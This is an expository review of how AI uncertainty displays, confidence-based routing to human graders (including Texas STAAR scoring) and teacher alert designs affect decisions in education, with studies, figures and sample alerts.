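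The researchers randomly assigned 48 people to each of four displays. The first showed no uncertainty. The second had a bar with a single score for the whole answer. The third was a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth shaded individual words, with darker red for greater uncertainty.

| | No warning | Whole answer | Each argument | Each word |
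|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Answered correctly | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |

Shading words made people more likely to agree with the AI. Agreement rose about as much when the AI was wrong (from 52% to 57%) as when it was right (from 83% to 89%), so the shading did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that it reassured people about parts of the answer. An unshaded word may look verified when the model only gave it a high probability.

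The diagram, by contrast, left agreement unchanged, but people checked less. They opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% when there was no warning, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. The paper gives lower link figures for the diagram group elsewhere, so the size of the drop in link use is uncertain. The researchers think people used the diagram in place of outside checks. The single score for the whole answer did not significantly change agreement or checking, though it slightly lowered people's confidence in their own answers.

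None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. This may be partly because the scores were not calibrated and the questions were hard to verify even with a web search. The displays also differed in more than their level of detail, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of detail. For example, the shading came from token probabilities, while the other two displays used scores that the model reported about itself. In a school, a more detailed display can lead a marker to check less.

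### Hedging correct answers by mistake

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studies hedging in a joint puzzle task. A person sees a target pattern and tells an AI which pieces to place, but only the AI sees the 24 available pieces. If the person asks for "the pink piece" and there are three pink pieces, the AI may pick the wrong one.

The researchers asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and calculated the entropy of the replies. A simple rule to hedge whenever entropy is above its median would apply to 57–68% of the wrong placements, but also to 41–48% of the correct ones.

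Entropy barely rose when the board contained similar pieces, although errors rose from 19% to 50%. The model often chose a single wrong piece with almost the same confidence, instead of spreading its estimate across the similar ones. A scoring engine could make the same kind of mistake with two answers that use similar words but mean different things.

To see how hedges affect people, Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people in the UK recordings of GPT-4.1 doing the task. For each placement, participants chose whether to accept it, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. Only 36% of the placements were correct. Each person saw one of five versions:

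| What people saw | Accepted correct placements | Accepted wrong placements |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message plus a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description plus hedges on wrong placements only | 74% | 36% |
| Description plus hedges chosen by entropy | 60% | 50% |
| Original message plus a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

Hedges chosen using the right answers worked almost as well as seeing the board, but no real system has those answers. When the researchers used entropy to choose the hedges instead, 29 of the 42 fell on wrong placements and 13 on correct ones. People accepted those 13 correct placements 49% of the time, compared with 87% when they saw only the description. Overall, people were not significantly better at telling right placements from wrong ones with these hedges than with the description alone.

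Misplaced hedges do more harm when the AI is usually right. The figures in the table imply that when the AI is right 36% of the time, people make the right choice about 56% of the time with the description and 54% with added entropy hedges. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right 80% of the time, they would make the right choice 71% and 58% of the time. This is a rough projection, since people would probably come to trust a more accurate AI more.

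The description is the easiest part to copy in a school. For every grade, a scoring engine can list the points it gave credit for, without first working out which grades are doubtful, and the marker can compare the list with the pupil's answer.

### Whether people learn to correct a bad signal

Teachers who use a tool for long enough might learn that its "80%" really means 60%. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested this kind of learning with 200 people online. In each of 50 rounds, an AI stated which colour of moving dots was most common and gave its confidence. The participant judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time.

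Participants saw one of four kinds of score, and most learned to use it:

| Confidence score | Accuracy in first 10 rounds | Accuracy in last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with the formula

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

where c is the confidence that the AI displays and v is how likely the person thinks it is to be right. The number b represents general trust in the AI, and w represents how strongly the person responds to changes in its confidence. When c is 50%, the last term is zero and only b matters. In the group whose scores were too high, the average b fell from 0.62 to −1.9. This means that people began by treating "50%" as a 65% chance of being right and ended by treating it as 13%.

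In the group that saw the reversed confidence scores, 44% of people were still right in no more than 60% of the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. People can apparently adjust to confidence scores that are always too high, but many can't get used to scores that are highest when the AI is wrong.

Conditions were much easier than in a school. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that someone who knew the best cut-off would have been right 97% of the time. When language models graded school science answers, their self-reported scores separated right grades from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, and practice can't make up for that. Participants also got 50 results in about nine minutes. Dana's teacher gets 20 results a year from the pupils below the threshold, so she would need two and a half years to get as many, and the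 school may have changed the tool by then. Markers are better placed to learn, because they can often tell whether a grade is right as soon as they read the answer.

### Before or after the teacher's own judgement

A tool can show its prediction beside the case from the start, or ask for the teacher's judgement first and then let her revise it. Showing the prediction first is faster but risks anchoring, where her judgement stays too close to the first figure she sees. Asking for her judgement first keeps her evidence separate from the model's, as the calculation for Dana requires, but she has to think about each pupil before getting any help.

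*Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education*, by Wang, Ni and colleagues, compared showing a model's prediction first with showing it after an initial judgement. In the study, 59 student teachers each predicted the final results of 25 pupils from eight facts, such as earlier marks, absences and parents' education. Of these student teachers, 29 saw the model's prediction first and the other 30 saw it after making their own. None of them found out whether their predictions were right.

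Whether participants saw the prediction before or after making their own judgment made no significant difference to accuracy. When they agreed with the model, the average error was 0.80 in both groups, on a measure that ran from 0 to 4. When they disagreed, it was 0.99 for those who saw the prediction first and 0.82 for those who judged first. That gap could be due to chance, and it is hard to interpret because the first group was rejecting a prediction they had already seen, while the second had formed a view before seeing it.

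Judging first lowered people's confidence in their decisions, especially when they disagreed with the model (5.26 out of 7, compared with 5.94). Wang and colleagues treat this as a problem because their analysis linked lower confidence to lower trust in the AI, and lower trust to larger errors. But the same analysis also linked higher confidence directly to larger errors, and several of the indirect effects were not statistically significant. Some loss of confidence may even be useful if it leads a teacher to look at the record again.

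The experiment did not compare flagged predictions with ordinary ones, and the participants did not know the pupils personally. It therefore gives no strong reason to prefer either order for accuracy alone. For a pupil like Dana, asking the teacher first still makes sense, because the main reason to consult the teacher is what the teacher knows about her.

### When a warning beats a blank

No experiment here gave practising teachers predictions about their own pupils and compared adding a warning to the uncertain ones with hiding them. In the nearest comparison, Bondi's, volunteers did slightly better when the uncertain prediction was hidden, but they had only the photograph that the AI had already analysed.

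A warning is therefore the better choice for Dana. Her teacher has other information about her, a 55% risk is well above the school's average, and the teacher could misread a blank as "not at risk". The warning should also explain that the prediction is uncertain because Dana's record is short.

Hiding the prediction is safer than showing it with a warning when the person sees only what the model saw, has little time to check, and the predictions are wrong about half the time. One example is a low-confidence suggested mark for an essay in a large pile, since the marker can read the essay without seeing that mark. If the confidence score barely separates right predictions from wrong ones, a warning is of little use because it will lead people to distrust many correct predictions.

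## Passing uncertain cases to human graders

Texas sends uncertain answers to human raters in its state tests, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, pupils in grades 3 to 10 produced 9,690,388 written answers in the spring 2024 reading and writing tests. The tests had 16 short questions, worth 1 or 2 points each, and eight essay questions. A rater gives an essay up to 3 points for ideas and up to 2 for language conventions, and the essay's total is the sum of two raters' scores.

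### The order of steps in Texas

An engine from the testing company Cambium Assessment first scores every answer. It uses measures of writing quality, such as grammar and sentence variety, and of meaning, and it learned to combine them from answers that humans had scored. The answers then go through four steps:

1. Fixed rules pick out answers that are blank, refuse the task ("I don't know"), have too few words, repeat the same text, are mainly in Spanish or copy the test materials. These answers get 0 and no human reads them.
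2. About 10% of answers go to human raters at random, as a check on the engine and the raters.
3. Answers with unfamiliar words or unusual scores go to expert raters.
4. Answers whose confidence is below the 10th percentile go to human raters.

The confidence score comes from a separate statistical model, which predicts whether the engine's score will match a human's. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) explains that low-confidence answers are often on the border between two scores.

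Raters do not see the engine's score, and the human score is final. One rater scores each short answer, a second rater scores a quarter of them as a check, and an expert settles any difference. Two raters score every essay, and an expert steps in if their scores for ideas or conventions are more than one point apart.

In its summary, the agency reports that the engine alone scored 72.2% of answers and humans scored 28.2%, which adds up to 100.4%. A later page gives 71.8% for the engine, and the counts for individual questions support that figure.

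The agency had planned to send about 25% of answers to human graders, but the actual share was higher because the scoring engine changed partway through. The engine started with models trained on trial questions from 2022 and 2023. After the tests, Cambium retrained it on some of the randomly chosen answers and rescored everything. Each version flagged about a tenth of answers as low-confidence, but they often flagged different ones, so about 16% of all answers went to human graders because of low confidence.

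### Zeros that no human checks

The fixed rules gave a 0 to about one essay in ten. The largest group, about 150,000 essays, had eight words or fewer. In grade 3, nearly 10% of essays were that short. In another 3.9% of all essays, at least 80% of the text matched the passage, question or directions.

The agency based these limits on how well the engine performed and on a judgement that such answers can't meet the minimum in the marking scheme. Marks are given for developing and organising ideas, which is almost impossible in eight words. Human raters have their own code for an "insufficient response", so most of these essays would probably get 0 from a human too.

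The rule gives a 0 based on word count, without estimating how likely that score is to be right. This makes it more like a line in the marking scheme that software applies than a confidence decision. Confidence becomes relevant only for essays just above the limit. If the engine gives one of these very short essays more than the minimum score, an expert reads it.

The random check also appears to skip these essays. It covered 9.0% of essays instead of 10%, and only 8.5% in grade 3, where the rules removed the most. We would expect those shares if the agency drew the sample from the remaining essays. The published agreement figures therefore do not cover the automatic zeros. This hardly matters for the word-count rule, because software counts words reliably. Copying is harder to judge, because a pupil might build a real argument around long quotations. The agency could find out how often that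 happens by having humans read a few hundred of these essays.

In the third step, experts read about 65,000 answers that the final engine had flagged for unfamiliar words. They gave nearly all of them 0, so the agency may stop routing such answers to experts. Essays with unusual scores were a better use of experts' time, and the experts gave them scores ranging from 0 to full marks. These essays included some that the engine's two internal models had scored more than a point apart.

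### Quadratic weighted kappa

The simplest way to compare an engine with a human is exact agreement, the share of answers that get the same score from both. But it treats a difference of one point like a difference of two, and it can be high by chance if most answers get the same score. Quadratic weighted kappa corrects for both:

QWK = 1 − Σ(w × O) / Σ(w × E)

The sums run over every possible pair of scores. O is the number of answers that got that pair. E is the number expected to get it if the engine and the human each kept their overall mix of scores but assigned them at random. The weight w is the square of the difference between the two scores, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

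Suppose that an engine and a human each score 100 answers from 0 to 2, and give the same score to 80 of them:

| Scores given by each | The other 20 answers | Exact agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 zeros, 40 ones, 30 twos | One point apart | 80% | 0.83 |
| 30 zeros, 40 ones, 30 twos | Two points apart | 80% | 0.33 |
| 10 zeros, 80 ones, 10 twos | One point apart | 80% | 0.50 |

In the first row, the weighted disagreement is 20, compared with 120 expected by chance, so kappa is 1 − 20/120. The last row has the same disagreements but a lower kappa, because when most answers get the same score, chance alone produces few large differences. Low-confidence answers tend to have middling scores, so their kappa can be lower even when the disagreements are the same.

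### How far humans and the engine agreed

The Texas Education Agency reports agreement for each question, and the table gives the average. The essay rows compare single readings, because the engine contains two models that each imitate one rater.

| | Random sample | Low-confidence sample |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers, exact agreement: engine and human | 87.1% | 72.5% |
| Short answers, exact agreement: two humans | 84.8% | 78.9% |
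| Short answers, kappa: engine and human | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Short answers, kappa: two humans | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Essays, kappa: one engine model and one human | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| Essays, kappa: two humans | 0.74 | 0.47 |

The confidence score clearly identifies answers that the engine scores less reliably. The agency concludes that humans should score these answers, and for short answers the figures support this. The engine agreed with human graders slightly more than they agreed with each other in the random sample, but less in the low-confidence sample.

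The case for human review is weaker for essays. Two humans disagreed about a low-confidence essay as much as a human and an engine model did, so many of these essays may have no obvious right score. Routing still helps somewhat, because two readings and an expert's decision on large differences give a steadier result than one reading. Kappa also fell partly because the spread of human scores was about a fifth smaller among low-confidence essays, an effect shown in the last row of the worked example. The smaller spread can't fully explain the fall, since exact agreement between the engine's and the humans' combined conventions scores also fell, from 58% to 38%.

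The random-sample figures may overstate the engine's performance, because Cambium had used some of the same answers to retrain it. Kappa was also 0.86 on short answers kept out of the training, but two raters had agreed on most of these, so they were probably easier to score.

Human raters disagreed with the engine's final score on 28% of the low-confidence short answers, or about 300,000 out of 1.06 million. A rough calculation from the random sample suggests that they would also have disagreed on about one in ten of the 4.6 million short answers that the engine scored alone, or more than 400,000. Most of the disagreements therefore probably lie outside the low-confidence group. Many would not be mistakes by the engine, since two humans also disagreed on 15% of short answers in the random sample.

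If parents or district staff doubt one of these scores, the district can ask for a human to rescore the answer, but this catches a mistake only if someone suspects it. The district pays a fee, which the Texas Education Agency waives if the score changes.

### Easy questions get as many reviews as hard ones

The engine ranks confidence separately for each question, so the threshold sends a similar share of answers to humans whether the question is easy or hard to score. Three questions show how differently that time pays off:

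| Low-confidence answers | Grade 9, 1 point | Grade 4, 2 points | Grade 10, 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to humans | 75,321 | 63,919 | 71,885 |
| Human and engine disagreed | 5% | 43% | 40% |
| Two humans disagreed | 5% | 38% | 23% |

On the grade 9 question, raters read about 20 answers for every score they changed, and they disagreed with each other as often as with the engine, so it is unclear what the 75,000 readings achieved. On the grade 4 question, they changed many scores, but a second human would have changed nearly as many of the raters' scores. Raters were most useful on the grade 10 question, because they agreed with each other far more often than with the engine.

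The cost rule that includes reviewers' mistakes would therefore move raters from the grade 9 question to the grade 10 question. The agency is considering a different threshold but aims to keep the total share at 25%.

### Scoring without sight of the machine's score

Texas hides the engine's score from raters to keep the two judgements independent. A rater who saw a "2" beside a borderline answer might accept it because of automation bias, which would inflate the measured agreement between rater and engine. Cambium also retrains the engine on human scores, so if the engine's scores influenced raters, it would partly be learning from its own earlier output.

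Li, Zhang and colleagues chose the same arrangement in *Learning When to Defer to Humans for Short Answer Grading*, citing the experiment in which Bondi's volunteers did best when they knew only that the AI had deferred. They also note a practical advantage, that humans can score at any time if they never need the machine's output.

### Human-level accuracy on average

Li and colleagues studied American middle school pupils' answers about the physics of roller coasters. One model marked each answer as incorrect, partly correct or correct. As in Texas, a second model predicted whether the first had made a mistake, and the researchers could make it more or less cautious. They tested it on 467 answers. The last column, calculated from their figures, covers only the answers that were not passed to human graders.

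| Share sent to humans | Accuracy overall | Accuracy of the model's own marks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 62% |
| 24% | 78% | 71% |
| 65% | 93% | 80% |

The second model did slightly better than a simple confidence threshold, which reached 76% overall while sending 27% of answers to humans. It had learned, among other things, that the first model's "correct" marks were more reliable than its other two kinds of mark.

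The human experts were also about 93% accurate, so Li and colleagues describe the last row as expert-level accuracy at two-thirds of the effort. But they calculated that accuracy by assuming that humans marked every answer sent to them correctly. If the humans had been right 93% of the time, overall accuracy would have been about 88%. The model also mismarked one in five of the answers that weren't sent to humans.

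That may be acceptable for the researchers' immediate purpose of coding 4,703 answers for a study of how pupils learn. Even there, they expected to save only 25% of the experts' work, because experts still had to mark answers for training and testing the two models. In an exam, an average of 93% gives little reassurance to pupils whose answers are marked by the model, so a school should ask for the accuracy of the automatic marks alone.

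### Filters for a calculus exam

Confidence can also come from what a student's other answers suggest. In *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam*, the language model GPT-5 graded 342 exams from a first-year university course, using the same marking scheme as the teaching assistants. The researchers then fitted an item response model to GPT-5's grades. It estimates each student's ability θ, along with the difficulty b of each step in the marking scheme and how sharply the step separates strong students from weak ones, a. The expected score on a step is

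p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

and the risk is the distance between this expectation and the score s that GPT-5 gave:

risk = |s − p|

Suppose the system accepts grades with a risk of at most 0.3. If a strong student has an expected score of 0.9 on a step and GPT-5 gives 0, the risk is 0.9, so a teaching assistant reviews the work. If a weak student with an expected score of 0.1 also gets 0, the risk is only 0.1 and the grade stands, even if both students wrote the same correct line in untidy handwriting.

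A second filter removes this unfairness by sending every step with a score of 0 to a human. With this filter and a stricter risk limit of 0.2, which left humans about 70% of the work, GPT-5's scores agreed very closely with the teaching assistants', with an R² of 0.95. (R² is the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other accounts for.) R² was 0.85 with no filter and 0.89 with the looser risk limit alone. The researchers consider only the 0.95 result good enough for a real exam.

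Both filters depend on GPT-5's grades. If GPT-5 misjudged the same step for nearly everyone, the item response model would rate the step as very hard or very easy, and the wrong grades would look normal. The second filter would flag them only if they were zeros.

The risk filter worked as intended on one student's answers. The student made a sign error in the first part of a problem, then continued correctly from the wrong result. The teaching assistant gave credit for the later steps, as the marking scheme allowed. GPT-5 was generally unable to give this credit, and the filter flagged four of its decisions in a row because the student had done well elsewhere.

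Some grading problems came from the design of the exam paper. GPT-5 received only the pages set aside for each question, so it missed work that students had written elsewhere. The researchers suggest marking answer spaces clearly and dividing the marking scheme into more steps, which would cost a school less than a better model.

### Retraining on teachers' corrections

When a human overrules a system, the correction can become training data. Raikote and colleagues' grading system, CHiL(L)Grader, retrains after each batch of answers. In their illustration, it grades an answer 3 out of 5 with 40% confidence, and a teacher changes the grade to 4. After retraining, it grades a similar answer 4 out of 5 with 80% confidence.

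Training a model only on corrections can erase what it learned earlier. For each corrected question, the system therefore adds examples from the three most similar questions in its original training data. Without these examples, kappa fell to 0.025, close to chance agreement. Texas avoids part of this problem by retraining on its random sample, which contains ordinary answers as well as difficult ones.

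Raikote and colleagues report that CHiL(L)Grader automatically graded 35–65% of answers with a kappa of at least 0.80. They picked thresholds that would usually keep coverage, the share of answers graded automatically, within that range. In their table of results, only two batches reached a kappa of 0.80, with coverage of 35% and 45%, and neither was a school science batch.

The best batch came from a university course in data mining. Kappa was 0.882 for the accepted answers and 0.535 for the rejected ones, so the confidence score separated them well. But the batch contained only 131 answers, and the system accepted 46 of them.

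It is less clear that the corrections improved the model. Much of the large rise in kappa, from 0.458 on this batch before retraining, may come from the system being more selective. It had accepted nearly 98% of the previous batch, which left only about three rejected answers to correct, and it then accepted 35% of the next batch.

Retraining also changes the confidence scores, so CHiL(L)Grader recalibrates them on the answers it has accepted. The researchers could do this because they had the true grade for every answer. In a real exam, nobody would have marked the accepted answers, so a school would need humans to mark a random sample of them, as Texas does, before it could recalibrate the scores.

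### Sending uncertain cases to a larger model

Human readers are slow and expensive, so some systems send uncertain cases to a larger AI model instead, an arrangement called a cascade. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) tested a cascade at Khan Academy, which runs an online learning platform. Pupils had explained their reasoning about high-school maths problems to a chatbot. For each conversation, a small language model decided whether the pupil had met a criterion and output a score from 0 to 100 for how likely its decision was to be right. If the score was below a threshold, the system used the decision of a larger model from the same developer.

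Three experts judged each of the 2,100 decisions, and Burleigh treated the majority view as correct. The table uses unweighted kappa, which is the same as weighted kappa for yes-or-no decisions.

| | Claude | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of the small model's confidence | 0.857 | 0.757 | 0.678 |
| Share sent to the larger model | 7% | 47% | 13% |
| Kappa, small model alone | 0.783 | 0.677 | 0.740 |
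| Kappa, cascade | 0.802 | 0.763 | 0.783 |
| Kappa, larger model alone | 0.819 | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| Saving compared with the larger model alone | 76% | 49% | 81% |

The Claude and GPT models' confidence separated right decisions from wrong ones much better than the self-reported scores in Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues' tests, where the average AUC was at most 0.64. The tasks were different, so newer models may not be the only reason. The small Gemini model gave only three different confidence values, nearly all close to 100, so a threshold could do little to separate its uncertain decisions from the rest. Its cascade was the only one clearly less accurate than the larger model alone. For Claude, the difference could be due to chance, but the 95% confidence interval includes a loss of up to 0.039.

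The cascade saves little money in absolute terms. At $9.49 per 1,000 decisions, the larger Claude model would cost about $950 for 100,000 decisions, compared with roughly $230 for the cascade. Burleigh suggests that speed may matter more. The Claude cascade cut the typical wait from 5.3 seconds to 2.1, which a pupil would notice if the chatbot had to judge every reply before continuing. A school that marks essays overnight could use the larger model for everything.

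Larger models also cannot replace humans on the hardest cases. On the decisions that small models passed to larger ones, kappa between the larger models and the experts was only 0.47 to 0.67, compared with 0.21 to 0.50 for the small models. A larger model gets the same conversation as input and may make the same mistakes. The small models were less confident when the three experts disagreed, so some of these cases are hard for people too.

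For results that matter to a pupil, a school could add a third step in which a human decides whenever the small and large models disagree. Burleigh did not test this, but with the Claude models, at most 7% of decisions would go to a human.

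## What alerts to teachers say and when they are sent

Most of the alerts a teacher receives can be wrong even when the system is right about nearly every pupil. Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, illustrate this with an invented system that predicts which of 1,000 pupils will fail their final physics exam:

| | Failed | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
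| Predicted to fail (alert) | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Predicted to pass (no alert) | 20 | 900 | 920 |

The system predicts correctly for 930 pupils, or 93%, but predicting a pass for everyone would be correct for 95% without finding any pupil who fails. Teachers receive 80 alerts, of which only 30 are right. Of the 50 pupils who fail, 20 get no alert, so the sensitivity is 60%.

Kieser and colleagues call that sensitivity only slightly better than a coin toss and consider using such a system unethical. The comparison is a little unfair, because tossing a coin for each pupil would take 500 alerts to catch about 25 of the 50, while the system catches 30 with 80 alerts. The more serious problem is that teachers may take the lack of an alert as a sign that a pupil is doing fine, and then look less closely at the 20 pupils the system missed.

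### The uncertain "will pass"

A precision of 37.5% is an average over all 80 alerts. A teacher deciding whether to send one pupil to summer school needs to know how likely that pupil is to fail, which could be 26% or 80%. Kieser and colleagues apply the same reasoning to pupils who get no alert, arguing that a very uncertain "will pass" should prompt the teacher to look more closely at that pupil. Only about 2% of the predicted passes were wrong, but some were much less certain than others.

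Suppose the system's risk estimates are well calibrated and it sends an alert when a pupil's risk of failing is 25% or more. Among the 920 pupils below that level, 80 have a risk between 10% and 25%, and 12 of them fail. Only 8 of the other 840 fail. If teachers also checked those 80 pupils, they would check 42 of the 50 pupils who fail instead of 30. With the losses used earlier to set alert thresholds (10 for a missed pupil and 1 for a check), the extra checks would add a loss of 80 and prevent a loss of 120, provided the checks are accurate.

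Most alert designs miss these pupils because the system alerts teachers only when it predicts a fail, regardless of confidence. Adding a confidence threshold may not help, since at Dana's school a pupil with a 20% risk of failing counts as a confident pass.

The extra checks double the number of pupils that teachers have to consider, and only 15% of the second group will fail. A school could therefore ask teachers to do less for this group, such as glancing at each pupil's last two pieces of work instead of holding a meeting.

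### Three sample alerts

A complete alert includes what the system observed, what it predicts, how certain the prediction is and why, what information is missing, what the teacher could do and by when, and how to dismiss or correct the alert. The three examples below are invented and have not been tested on teachers. The first is a poor alert about Dana, who joined the school three weeks ago and has a predicted 55% risk of failing maths.

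> Dana: HIGH RISK (maths). Immediate intervention recommended.

Dana's teacher can't check any of this. The label hides the fact that failing is only slightly more likely than passing, and "intervention" could mean anything from a chat to a move to a lower set. A better alert for the same pupil might read:

> Dana may be at risk of failing maths this year. In her three weeks here she has handed in three of six homeworks and scored 9 and 11 out of 20 in two quizzes. About 55 in 100 earlier pupils with similar records failed. This estimate is uncertain because the record is short and the system has no marks from her old school.
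>
> Could you ask her by Friday which of this term's topics she has already covered?
>
> Reply: Most of them / Few of them / I am already helping her / Something here is wrong

The teacher can compare the homework and quiz marks in the alert with her own mark book. If she excused Dana from two of the homeworks, she will see that the record is wrong and can correct it before anyone acts on the prediction.

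What an alert should request depends on why the prediction is uncertain. Dana's record is short, so her alert includes a question about her old school. For a pupil with a full year of mixed results, the alert should suggest a conversation instead. Both steps are small and easy to reverse, which suits a prediction that is wrong nearly half the time. The answer is due on Friday so that the tool can use it in its next predictions on Monday.

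The four replies need to be separate so that whoever later calculates the alerts' precision can interpret each one correctly. If the teacher replies "I am already helping her" and Dana then passes, the alert may still have been correct, because the help may be why she passed. A single "dismiss" button would mix such cases with false alarms.

The better alert is also much longer than the poor one. Twenty alerts of that length would total well over 1,500 words every Monday, so the school might show only the first sentence, the reason for the uncertainty and the question, and put the rest behind a link.

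The third text is for Sam, who has too little data for any prediction:

> There is no maths prediction for Sam this week. He joined on Thursday, and the system has no marks or homework for him yet. This does not mean that he is on track.
>
> Could you give him the ten-minute starter test by next Friday? The system will use the result the following Monday.
>
> Reply: Test done / I have marks from his old school / He does not take maths here

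This alert gives no percentage because the tool would have to fill Sam's record with course averages to produce one, and the number would then describe other pupils. The alert includes the sentence about being on track because people may read a missing prediction as good news. The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment seem to have done this despite a warning at the start. Repeating the warning in each message might work better, but that is a guess.

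### Displaying, alerting and advising

*What information should CSCL teacher dashboards provide* (van Leeuwen, Rummel and van Gog, 2019) divides teacher dashboards into three types by how much of the thinking each leaves to the teacher. (CSCL stands for computer-supported collaborative learning, in which pupils work together on a task through software.) The first type, "mirroring", only displays data about the pupils.

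| Type | What Dana's teacher would see | What is left for her to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Display | Marks and homework for the whole class | Who needs attention, why, and what to do |
| Alert | The same data, with a symbol beside Dana's name | Why Dana needs attention, and what to do |
| Advise | The same data and symbol, with a note that Dana seems to lack some earlier topics | Whether the note is right |

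They compared the three types in an experiment with 53 trainee and newly qualified primary teachers in the Netherlands. Each teacher saw data from eight invented lessons in which five pairs of pupils worked on fractions. In six of the lessons, one pair had a problem, such as guessing answers or letting one pupil do all the work. The data included how many attempts each pair needed and how much each pupil talked. The alerting version put an exclamation mark beside the pair with the problem, and the advising version added a short explanation.

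| | Display | Alert | Advise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons judged correctly (out of 8) | 6.5 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| Average time per lesson | 59 seconds | 60 seconds | 69 seconds |
| Kinds of evidence cited | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Depth of explanation (1–4) | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance, so neither alerts nor advice clearly helped teachers find the right pair. But the task was fairly easy, because teachers had only five pairs to compare and up to seven minutes for each lesson. An alert should help more when a teacher has thirty pupils and a few seconds. Van Leeuwen and colleagues also cite a 2015 study by Martinez-Maldonado and others that compared a display with an alerting dashboard. In that study, teachers' feedback significantly affected students' achievement only when the teachers had alerts.

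Teachers who received advice with the display gave more developed explanations of the problem than teachers who had only the display, but they cited less evidence from the data. Perhaps the advice had already supplied an explanation, so they saw less need to build one from the figures. This saves time if the advice is right. But the advice always pointed to the right pair, so the experiment can't show what teachers would do with wrong advice.

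The teachers used their own judgement when reading the notes. In one lesson a pair had drifted off the task, which the researchers had classed as a cognitive problem, meaning one with the content of the work. Only about one in six of the advised teachers who had found the right pair agreed, while half thought the problem was both cognitive and social. They had good reason to doubt the note, because the system was meant to measure how much the pupils talked, not what they said. One teacher objected that "you do not know what the children are saying to each other".

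Advice is risky when the prediction is uncertain, because it adds a second inference about the cause. Suppose Dana has a 55% risk of failing, and the tool picks the right cause for 70% of pupils who are on course to fail. The chance that she is on course to fail for the reason given is then 0.55 × 0.70, or about 39%, so a note telling her teacher to reteach fractions would probably be wrong.

When a prediction is uncertain, an alert that shows its evidence is therefore better than one that gives advice about the cause. The tool can still suggest how to find out more, since asking Dana which topics she has covered is useful whatever she answers. A display alone is enough for a teacher who already looks at every pupil's record, but it is little help to one who rarely opens the dashboard.

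### ClassAid's three alerts

Some alerts are useful only during the lesson. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ClassAid*, describe a system for programming classes in which every student works with an AI assistant while the instructor follows the class on a dashboard. The instructor can set each student's assistant to give hints, provide code, choose between the two or stay silent. The dashboard has three types of alert:

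| Alert | What triggers it | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The assistant, when free to choose, provides code three times in a row | The student relies on ready-made answers |
| Process | The student gives three "dislikes" to the assistant's replies in one task | The help does not suit the student |
| Outcome | The student finishes a task in under three minutes | The student has not engaged with it properly |

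These triggers are simple counts and times, so none of the alerts has a confidence score. An instructor can easily check whether a student finished in under three minutes, but that doesn't establish whether the student has a problem. The class averaged 21 minutes on one task and 17 on the other, so a three-minute finish is unusual, but the student may have already known the material.

Zhang and colleagues tried ClassAid in one 75-minute class with 54 graduate students. The students had 50 minutes to complete two tasks while an instructor and two teaching assistants watched the dashboard. The system raised 15 alerts: four agent, three process and eight outcome. Staff dealt with all the agent and process alerts and apparently five of the outcome alerts (the paper calls these five "code alerts").

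That is about one alert every three minutes, or five for each member of staff. Three people can manage this easily, but it would be harder for a teacher who is alone with the class and also answering questions.

Alerts prompted only part of what the staff did. They looked at the records of 46 students, changed the assistant's settings for 22 and helped five in person. They also opened students' records because of repeated requests for answers, errors in code and low scores. One of the most useful findings, from the chart of common errors, was that many students were stuck on a concept the instructor had forgotten to explain, which she could then explain to everyone at once. When many students have the same problem, one message about the class is better than a separate alert for each student.

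Process alerts depend on students rating the assistant, so a student who gets poor help but never clicks "dislike" will not trigger one. The students disliked only 24 of the 1,107 replies they received.

Staff could click "Mark as Handled" to clear an alert. This kept the list short but didn't record whether the alert was right, and Zhang and colleagues don't report the alerts' precision. The trial shows that a small team can use such alerts during a lesson, but without a comparison class it can't show that students learn more as a result.

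Eight programming educators, two of whom had helped with the early design interviews, later tried the system using recorded data from the class. One pointed out that the dashboard identifies students who often ask for direct answers but leaves instructors to search for those questions. Including two or three of them in the alert would save instructors this search.

### Summaries of students' conversations with AI

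Showing teachers the evidence can conflict with students' privacy. *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (Ma, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents MRDash, a prototype that hides students' conversations with an AI tutor from the instructor, because students who feel watched may ask fewer questions. After each conversation, a second AI writes a short summary for the instructor. It sorts the student's questions into types, such as planning a solution or fixing an error, and lists possible risks, such as asking for answers without checking them.

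The designers wanted instructors to treat the risks as indicators, not verdicts, and paired them with suggestions for following up. This is appropriate because the inference is uncertain. A student who asks for a complete solution may be copying it or comparing it with one they have already written.

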